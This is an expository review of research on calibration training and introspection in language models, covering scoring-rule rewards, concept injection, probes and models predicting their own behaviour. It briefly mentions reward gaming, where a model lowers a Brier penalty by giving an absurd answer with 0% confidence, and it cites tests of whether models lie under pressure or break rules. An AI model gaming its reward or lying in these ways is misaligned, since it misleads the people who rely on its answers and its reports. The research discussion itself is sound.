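Supervised training requires someone to work out the right confidence for each example. With a scoring rule, developers can instead have the model state a confidence q and penalise it according to whether the answer was right. The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one. On average, it is lowest when q equals p, the probability that the answer is right.

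Used alone, this penalty could encourage bad answers. An honest model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It could reduce this to zero by giving an absurd answer and stating a confidence of 0%. Damani and colleagues therefore add one point for a right answer, which makes the expected reward

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

When the model honestly states its chance of being right (q = p), its average reward is p². This rises with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model says "60%" and 0.20 if it says "100%". Another answer with a 30% chance earns at most 0.09.

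Damani and colleagues show that the method needs a score with bounded penalties, and that the point for a correct answer has to be large enough to outweigh them. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, but its penalties are unbounded. With it, an honest "60%" has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores zero.

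Guessing still earns a positive expected reward under the Brier version, since p² is positive for any answer that might be right. The reward encourages the model to state low confidence in its guesses, and users can then choose their own confidence threshold.

The value of p also depends on which answers the model can tell apart. A date is either right or wrong, so "60%" can only mean that 60% of the answers that look the same to the model as this one are right. If a model can only tell easy topics from hard ones, the best it can do is state its average accuracy on each. The reward therefore encourages informative statements but doesn't require the model to use anything beyond the question to make them.

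### Results in and out of the training domain

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with this reward on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on two paragraphs. They had removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets on trivia, maths, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
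|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 54% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second network that predicts errors | 63% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 54% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy, and it nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. Discrimination improved less. The token probabilities of the model trained only for right answers had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly better than the trained confidence number, but only 0.60 on the other datasets. On HotpotQA, an outsider could also see from the prompt that paragraphs were missing, and so could have predicted some of the errors.

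On the other sets, the AUROC stayed almost as high, but stated confidence still differed from accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. A user in a new subject could rely on the order of the confidence scores more than on their values. A version trained on maths transferred less well, with an AUROC of 0.67 on maths and 0.60 elsewhere.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether a model's confidences were consistent with each other. When a model gives different answers to the same question in different runs, at most one can be right, so its confidences in them should total no more than 100%. On HotpotQA, the totals were close to 100%. On other datasets they were often higher, though less so than after ordinary reinforcement learning.

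The calibration-trained model wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number. Without this analysis, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When the researchers asked the model trained only for right answers to write a similar analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the calibration reward.

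### What calibration training changes inside the model

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same reward, written as 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. On factual questions, the ECE of their model's stated confidence fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. They then compared the model before and after training.

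The training mainly changed the probabilities of the digits in the stated confidence and barely affected the words of the reasoning. The activations at those digits also kept nearly the same overall structure in every layer, by a standard measure of similarity. Guo and colleagues then converted activations from the later layers into digits. In the original model, these moved towards high numbers for both right and wrong answers. After training, many wrong answers led to low numbers.

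Guo and colleagues conclude that the training sharpened a confidence signal that the model already had. This fits Lin and colleagues' success with 50 examples and the evidence that probes find more information in activations than models state. But a similarity measure that summarises thousands of activations could miss a small change that matters. Guo and colleagues also tried copying activations between runs, and they call the results suggestive rather than definitive.

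Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. Under this scoring, the marker raises the expected score when p, the probability of a right answer, is below about 57%, because 3.5p is then greater than 5p − 2(1 − p). Across six sets of questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. This training changed the structure of the later layers considerably more than training on stated confidence did. The model may have had to develop a new internal state to learn to interrupt its reasoning with a warning.

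### Whether a trained statement is only a trained move

Meyer and colleagues warn that stated confidence "may reflect learned rhetoric rather than internal uncertainty". Calibration training seems to strengthen this worry, because a model writes "60%" as a result of being rewarded for such numbers. But a history of rewards doesn't show what the model is responding to when it gives a particular number. Human weather forecasters also learn from feedback when to say "70%", and this doesn't show that their forecasts are uninformative.

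Training can teach a model a *fixed phrase*, which it writes however likely its answer is to be right. The first distillation attempt did roughly this with "95%". A fixed phrase has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives no information about whether the answer is right. Training can also teach a *mapping*, a rule that makes what the model writes depend on the case, and this can be highly informative. The mapping may be based on features of the question, such as the number of digits in a sum, or on the model's own state as it processes the question.

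Shuffling the training targets keeps the confidence words and their frequencies but removes any link between them and the model's success. This tests whether the model has learned to match its stated confidence to its success or only to repeat the phrases. Using arbitrary labels such as "john" rules out the possibility that the model is copying how people use confidence words. Neither test shows whether the model bases its stated confidence on the question or on its own internal state. Testing the model on new subjects helps, because a rule based on the digits in a sum is useless for trivia, but some signs of difficulty are common to many subjects.

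A stronger test is to change the model's internal state while keeping the question the same. Kumaran and colleagues did this by swapping activations between questions, which changed Gemma's ratings. Repeating the swaps before and after calibration training would show whether the training had strengthened the link between the state and the ratings. Researchers could also teach a calibration-trained model new facts without training it further to state its confidence. Its confidence on questions about those facts should rise if it depends on the model's internal state, and stay the same if it depends only on the topic.

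A model's stated confidence may not reflect what the model believes, even if it depends on the model's internal state. Calibration training rewards numbers that match the facts, whether or not the model's credence changes to match those numbers. A realist would therefore check whether the training also makes the model more willing to withhold or look up answers it now rates low. Guo and colleagues found that the training changed little besides the stated numbers, which suggests that a model can learn to state better numbers without becoming more cautious in its reasoning.

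## Whether the statement draws on the model's own state or only on the question

A model that says it is 40% sure of a date may be basing that figure only on the question. The dates of minor battles are hard for almost everyone, and a person who had noticed this could write "40%" beside the answer without knowing anything about the model. If models do the same, their confidence can be well calibrated and can separate right answers from wrong ones while reflecting only how hard the questions are, rather than the models' own state.

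To rule out this explanation, researchers look for privileged access, the advantage a system has over outsiders with the same public information. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger. You can feel that you are hungry, while other people have to work it out from what you say and do.

Privileged access to an opinion is different from private information about the facts. Two forecasters who study the same chart may both be 70% sure of rain. Neither can predict the rain better than the other, but each knows their own opinion without asking. Similarly, if an outsider can predict a model's mistakes as well as the model can, the model's stated confidence gives no private information about whether its answer is right, though it may still be an accurate report of the model's credence.

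### Three standards for introspection

Philosophers traditionally describe *introspection* as a way of knowing one's own mental states that involves privileged access. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) set a lower standard in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They count a model's self-description as introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the state it describes.

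Comșa and Shanahan apply this standard to two cases. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process. It said it had jotted down words and read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. They don't count this as introspection, because the model was most likely imitating the way people describe writing.

The other case concerns temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's sampling is. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in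 quivering scents" and answered "high". The temperature affected the answer through the sentence, so they count this as a minimal case of introspection. They suggest that a model could similarly assess its uncertainty by privately generating several answers and checking how far they agree.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this standard is too low. If an experimenter takes a feverish person's temperature while they sleep and shows them the thermometer when they wake up, the person can correctly say that they have a fever. The fever helped to cause that statement, but the person only read a thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require that a model learn about its internal state by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

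They also repeated the temperature test on four newer GPT and Gemini models, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Their estimates of their own temperature were no more accurate than those of other models that saw the same request and sentence, and no better than chance. These answers therefore mostly fail Comșa and Shanahan's accuracy requirement as well.

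The condition about computation matters for statements of confidence. An outsider who wants to know how often a model gives the same answer may have to run it 20 times. A model that could state that share in a single run would have an advantage over an outsider limited to the same amount of computation, even though the outsider could find the same number with more runs. But the condition also makes introspection depend on who the outsiders are. A model could lose the ability without changing, because someone had built a better judge of it that used less computation. This makes sense for a user, who would no longer need to ask the model, but it is an odd way to describe what happens inside the model.

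Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, also require *second-order computation*, by which they mean that the model represents something about its own representations, such as that it produced an answer by guessing. They add this requirement because a model's decision that a film review is positive depends on activations that an outsider may not see, but nobody would call that decision introspection. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceeded a certain size could be perfectly reliable without meeting the requirement. Lindsey similarly requires a model to represent its own state before describing it.

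Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers explain self-knowledge without such inner monitoring. A model that answers "How sure are you?" by thinking again about the battle doesn't meet Singh and colleagues' standard, but it does what Evans thought people do. The standard is therefore too strict as a general test of whether a statement is a report. It is better suited to testing the stronger claim that models can inspect their own processing.

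### Two models that know different things

Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate self-knowledge from general difficulty by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different pretraining text. Model A trained on four passes through a high-quality collection, while Model B trained on one pass through it plus a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained each model to predict P(IK), the probability that it would answer a trivia question correctly, using a record of its own successes, and looked at 650 test questions that only A got right and 826 that only B got right.

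| Test questions | Model A's mean prediction | Model B's mean prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The 650 that only A answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| The 826 that only B answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave a higher average P(IK) to the group of questions it could answer. If P(IK) measured only how hard questions are for everyone, both models should have given the higher average to the same group. The differences are only 5 to 7 percentage points, though, so most of what P(IK) measured was common to both models.

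Even these differences don't establish privileged access. Model A might have learned from its record that it does well on geography, and an outsider with the same record could learn that too. In a second experiment, the researchers trained both models on the same record. Both then predicted A's success equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863 each. B had a small advantage in predicting its own success, with 0.872 to A's 0.846.

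### Other models as judges

Later studies compared models that differ more. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether each of them would answer MMLU questions correctly. When given both the question and the model's answer, Qwen made more accurate predictions about both models, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly. Without the answer, neither model had an advantage in predicting its own success. Llama's predictions about itself were 77.6% accurate, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were 78.2% accurate.

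These two percentages are weak evidence. Llama got 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting "right" would have done about as well as either model. The AUROCs that Xiao and colleagues report for judging answers already given are more useful, because a constant prediction would score only 0.5.

| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B's answers | Gemma 3 27B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, stating its confidence | 0.805 | 0.738 |
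| Qwen3 32B, stating its confidence | 0.833 | 0.725 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on the graded answers of eight models | 0.890 | 0.865 |

The untrained outsider, Qwen3 32B, was slightly better than Llama at judging Llama's answers and slightly worse than Gemma at judging Gemma's. The trained outsider was clearly the best judge of both, although it was much smaller than Gemma. It had access to graded answers from both models, which Llama and Gemma did not have when they judged themselves. For someone who has such graded answers, training a separate judge is therefore a better option than asking the model.

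In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons of this kind can hide private information. In their tests, two models of similar size were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. One model can therefore predict another's success quite well just from signs of its own ability to answer the question.

Researchers trained probes to predict whether each of three models would answer a question correctly, using activations recorded while a model read the question. Some probes used the model's own activations and others used another model's. Over all the questions, a model's own activations predicted its success little or no better than the best of the other models' activations. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions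 and none for maths.

Selecting questions that only one of the two models can answer puts the outsider at a disadvantage. If its own memory usually helps it predict the other model's success, that memory will mislead it on these questions. But for that to happen, the outsider's activations must contain information about what it knows itself. Each model took both roles, so the result still suggests that models carry some private information about their factual memory, even if 5% is a poor measure of how much.

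The contrast between facts and maths is plausible. Whether a model has memorised a fact depends on its training text, and a signal that it recognises a name could reveal whether it has. The difficulty of a maths problem is easier to see in the problem itself. But Ashuach and colleagues studied probes, so their results don't show that a model's statements use this information. The advantage also isn't universal. In the word-naming study by Xia, Zhang and colleagues, other models' failures predicted a model's failures better than probes on its own activations did.

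### What models predict about themselves

Another way to test self-knowledge is to ask a model how it would behave in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) did this with nine tests of behaviour, including how often models give in to a user who disagrees, break rules or lie under pressure. One test covered capability, measured as accuracy in different subjects. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

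For each test, they calculated how strongly different predictions correlated with what the model actually did.

| Basis of the prediction | Capability test | Average over the tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model on itself, given only a description | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact questions | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", shown the exact questions | 0.40 | 0.28 |
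| Other models on themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.83 | 0.53 |

Models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI in general. The figures for other models aren't directly comparable with one model's predictions, because they are averages over several models, which removes some random error. A fairer test is whether a model's answers fit its own behaviour better than that of other models. They did, but only by 0.02 on average. The larger recent models showed no detectable improvement on this test.

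Blandfort and Pawar also estimated how much there was for a model to know about itself. If *r* is the correlation between a model's results and the average of the others, and *c* is the highest correlation that random error in the measurements allows, the part specific to the model is

1 − (r / c)²

This was only about 0.04 for the capability test. Models do poorly on the same subjects, so a model could describe its own strengths almost perfectly using only how hard each subject is for AI in general. At the subject level, question difficulty is nearly a complete explanation. But these results are averages over whole subjects, so they don't show whether a model can predict which questions within a subject it will get wrong.

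On tests of whether models followed a company's rules, most of the variation was specific to the model, so there was much more to know. Self-predictions were still weak there, even when the models saw the questions. (In these tests the questions show only how a long interaction begins, which makes prediction hard for anyone.)

The best-known positive result concerns much narrower predictions. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict features of its own output, such as the second character of its response to a given prompt. They trained another model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the other model predicted it, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. Comșa and Shanahan point out that the effect was small and held only for short tasks.

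Singh and colleagues accept that this could be privileged access, but not that it shows second-order computation. The model may predict its output by silently working out what it would write. That would still be useful for statements about knowledge, because a model could judge whether it knows a date by starting to retrieve it, and an outsider with a different memory could not check this way.

### Asking models about grammar

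Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise another objection to Binder and colleagues. A model may predict itself better than a second model does simply because the second model is very different from it. A fair comparison needs a second model that is nearly identical to the first.

They tested this on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". The researchers computed the model's internal preference from the probabilities it gave to the two sentences:

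D = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked each model directly, for example, which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured each reply. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its replies should match its own D better than the D of a near-identical model. The models tested included versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

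The more similar two models were, the better one's replies generally matched the other's probabilities, but a model's replies did not match its own probabilities significantly better than those of nearly identical models. Even within a single model, the correlation between replies and D never exceeded 0.25. The researchers got the same result when they asked which word better continued a text, including texts made of nonsense or random words. Most models answered questions about grammar accurately, so they had understood the questions.

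This is good evidence that these models don't draw on their sentence probabilities when asked about grammar. It is weaker evidence that they failed to introspect, because people who judge a sentence ungrammatical usually think about the sentence, not about how likely they would be to say it. Similarly, the probabilities of Gemma's answers explained only a tenth of the variation in its confidence ratings. Both results count against the idea that models read out their token probabilities, but a model might still be able to report the outcome of some other evaluation.

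### Injecting a concept

Lindsey used *concept injection* to test access to internal states more directly, by changing a model's state and asking whether it noticed anything. To represent a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added this difference to its activations, and asked what it detected. Someone who sees only the prompt cannot tell which trials include an injection.

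Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model first said it had detected a thought and then correctly named the injected concept. This excludes trials in which the model starts talking about the concept, such as dust, and then infers from its own words that something is wrong. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported detecting one.

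Zero false alarms in 100 trials suggests a true rate below about 3%, so a correct detection has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.2 / 0.03, or about 7. Opus 4.1's failure to report an injection is only weak evidence that there wasn't one, because it misses most of them. In one trial with the concept "ocean", it mentioned that the ocean remained calm while denying that it had detected anything.

Lindsey tested whether the injections make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model did not say "yes" more often. In another test, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it didn't belong. When asked about it afterwards, the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word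 as intended. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model's judgement must have depended on something a reader could not see.

The results depend on the model and on how it was trained. The base models Lindsey tested did no better than chance. Among post-trained models other than Opus 4 and 4.1, more capable models did not consistently outperform less capable ones.

### Simpler explanations

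Singh and colleagues argue that a model's success in concept-injection tests doesn't show that it detects interference with its activations, because it may only be detecting that something is unusual. They tested this by adding a condition in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could often detect real injections and rarely reported one in normal trials, as in Lindsey's study. But they also described the manipulated prompts as injections. When Singh and colleagues added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama still mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose no interference. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish injections from manipulated prompts.

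*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) adds that models can detect an anomaly even when they can't identify the injected concept. This fits the idea of a general alarm, but it doesn't explain the trials in which Opus 4.1 named the concept correctly. Singh and colleagues could not test Opus 4.1 because Anthropic doesn't give outsiders access to the activations of its Claude models.

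A model that could detect only that something was wrong would still have some access to its internal state. Someone who feels ill without knowing whether the cause is food or a virus has still learned something about their own condition. Similarly, a sense that an answer came out oddly could inform a model's statements about what it knows, even if the model couldn't explain why. Singh and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against the claim that models recognise injections as such, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they respond to their own states.

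Singh and colleagues' criticism of a different method is more damaging. Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, shown the model some labeled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The model could have succeeded without access to its activations, by noticing what the sentences in each group had in common. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers did as well as the model or better when trained on only the initial numerical codes for the words, before the model had processed them.

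Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study of what models believe. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had measured whether a model kept to its stored knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when a prompt claimed that the capital was Rome. They sorted the strength of the stored belief into three groups and asked models to predict the group. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. A classifier given only the names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time for Llama and 57% for Gemma. Singh and colleagues suggest that the classifier used simple properties such as how common the names are. This is the question-difficulty explanation again, since models tend to remember facts about common names better.

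When a classifier matches a model's accuracy, the model may have used the same information as the classifier, or it may have drawn on its own state and reached the same accuracy. The classifier results show that the original experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Singh and colleagues also shuffled the labels before defining the two groups, so that the groups no longer had a meaning the model could guess from the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. This rules out the possibility that the model has easy access to just any pattern in its activations, however arbitrary. But people can often tell when they are unsure, even though nobody expects them to report an arbitrary combination of signals from their nerve cells.

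### A "no" with less confidence

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) compared what models said about changes to their activations with what researchers could read from the activations. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters while they processed ordinary test questions, then asked the models whether their computation had changed and how sure they were. *Sham* trials used the same questions but left the activations unaltered.

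The yes-or-no answers were no better than chance. In the largest experiment, with 11,216 pairs of altered and sham trials, the AUROC was 0.5007. Some models gave nearly the same answer every time. Qwen2.5 7B always answered that nothing had changed, while Mistral 7B reported a change in 95% of altered trials and 90% of sham trials.

The activations did contain the information. Probes identified altered trials with 96% accuracy in Qwen and 75% in Mistral, and made no errors when reading the activations at several later layers. Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen to report such alterations. The trained copy answered correctly on all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials, with alterations it had not seen in training. The untrained models therefore failed to put the information into words.

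Qwen's answer was always "no change", but its confidence in that answer averaged 86% when nothing had been altered and 62% after an alteration. The AUROC of this confidence was 0.647, so in about 65% of pairs of one altered and one unaltered trial, counting ties as half, confidence was lower in the altered trial.

This is the largest of eight estimates, and only one other model showed a similar but weaker effect, so the result needs to be replicated. The alteration might also have disturbed the model and lowered its stated confidence without the model representing that anything had happened, which Ferrara calls *first-order leakage*. Even so, when Qwen answers "No change, 62% sure", the 62% is evidence of a change, and could be more informative than the answer itself to a listener who has a record of Qwen's answers.

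These results don't contradict Lindsey's, because Ferrara's models were much smaller and an arbitrary change to activations, unlike "dust", has no name. But a drop in confidence like Qwen's could matter for ordinary questions. If trouble retrieving a date disturbed a model's processing and lowered its stated confidence, the number would carry information that the question alone does not. It would pass the test that Song, Lederman and colleagues propose if no outsider could do as well with the same amount of computation, even if it failed the requirement of second-order computation.

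### What different listeners gain

Confidence that reflects only difficulty still helps a user who can't judge how hard a question is, but it adds nothing for one who can. In an invented example, a pharmacist asks two models the same 100 equally obscure questions about drug interactions and knows that each model gets 30% of such questions right. Model C's confidence reflects only difficulty, so it states 30% confidence in every answer. Model D has some access to whether it has retrieved a fact. It states 60% confidence in 40 answers, of which 24 are right, and 10% in the other 60, of which 6 are right.

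Both models are perfectly calibrated and equally accurate. Model C adds nothing to what the pharmacist knew. Model D's 60% has a likelihood ratio of (24/30) / (16/70) = 3.5, and its confidence provides 0.21 of a possible 0.88 bits of information about whether an answer is right. Without such a difference, there would be no sign that the model's confidence contains anything beyond the difficulty of the question. But the difference would not prove privileged access, because a better-informed outsider might also be able to pick out the 24 right answers.

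Most of the evidence suggests that current models are closer to Model C than to Model D when the comparison is with another capable model. The most likely exception is factual memory, where both Kadavath and colleagues and Ashuach and colleagues found small advantages. A company that has trained a software judge on a model's graded answers, as Xiao and colleagues did, may learn little more by asking the model how sure it is. Few individual users have such a judge. They can ask a second model to assess the answer, though both models may make the same mistake.

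Private information matters most when a model's knowledge has unusual gaps. Suppose a developer removes a model's knowledge of certain common diseases to prevent misuse, and a medical student then asks about one of them. Other models find the question easy, so if the model based its confidence on general difficulty, it would stay confident while answering wrongly. Its confidence would fall only if it depended on what the model itself could still retrieve. Neither the student nor another model could tell from the question alone that the answer was likely to be wrong.
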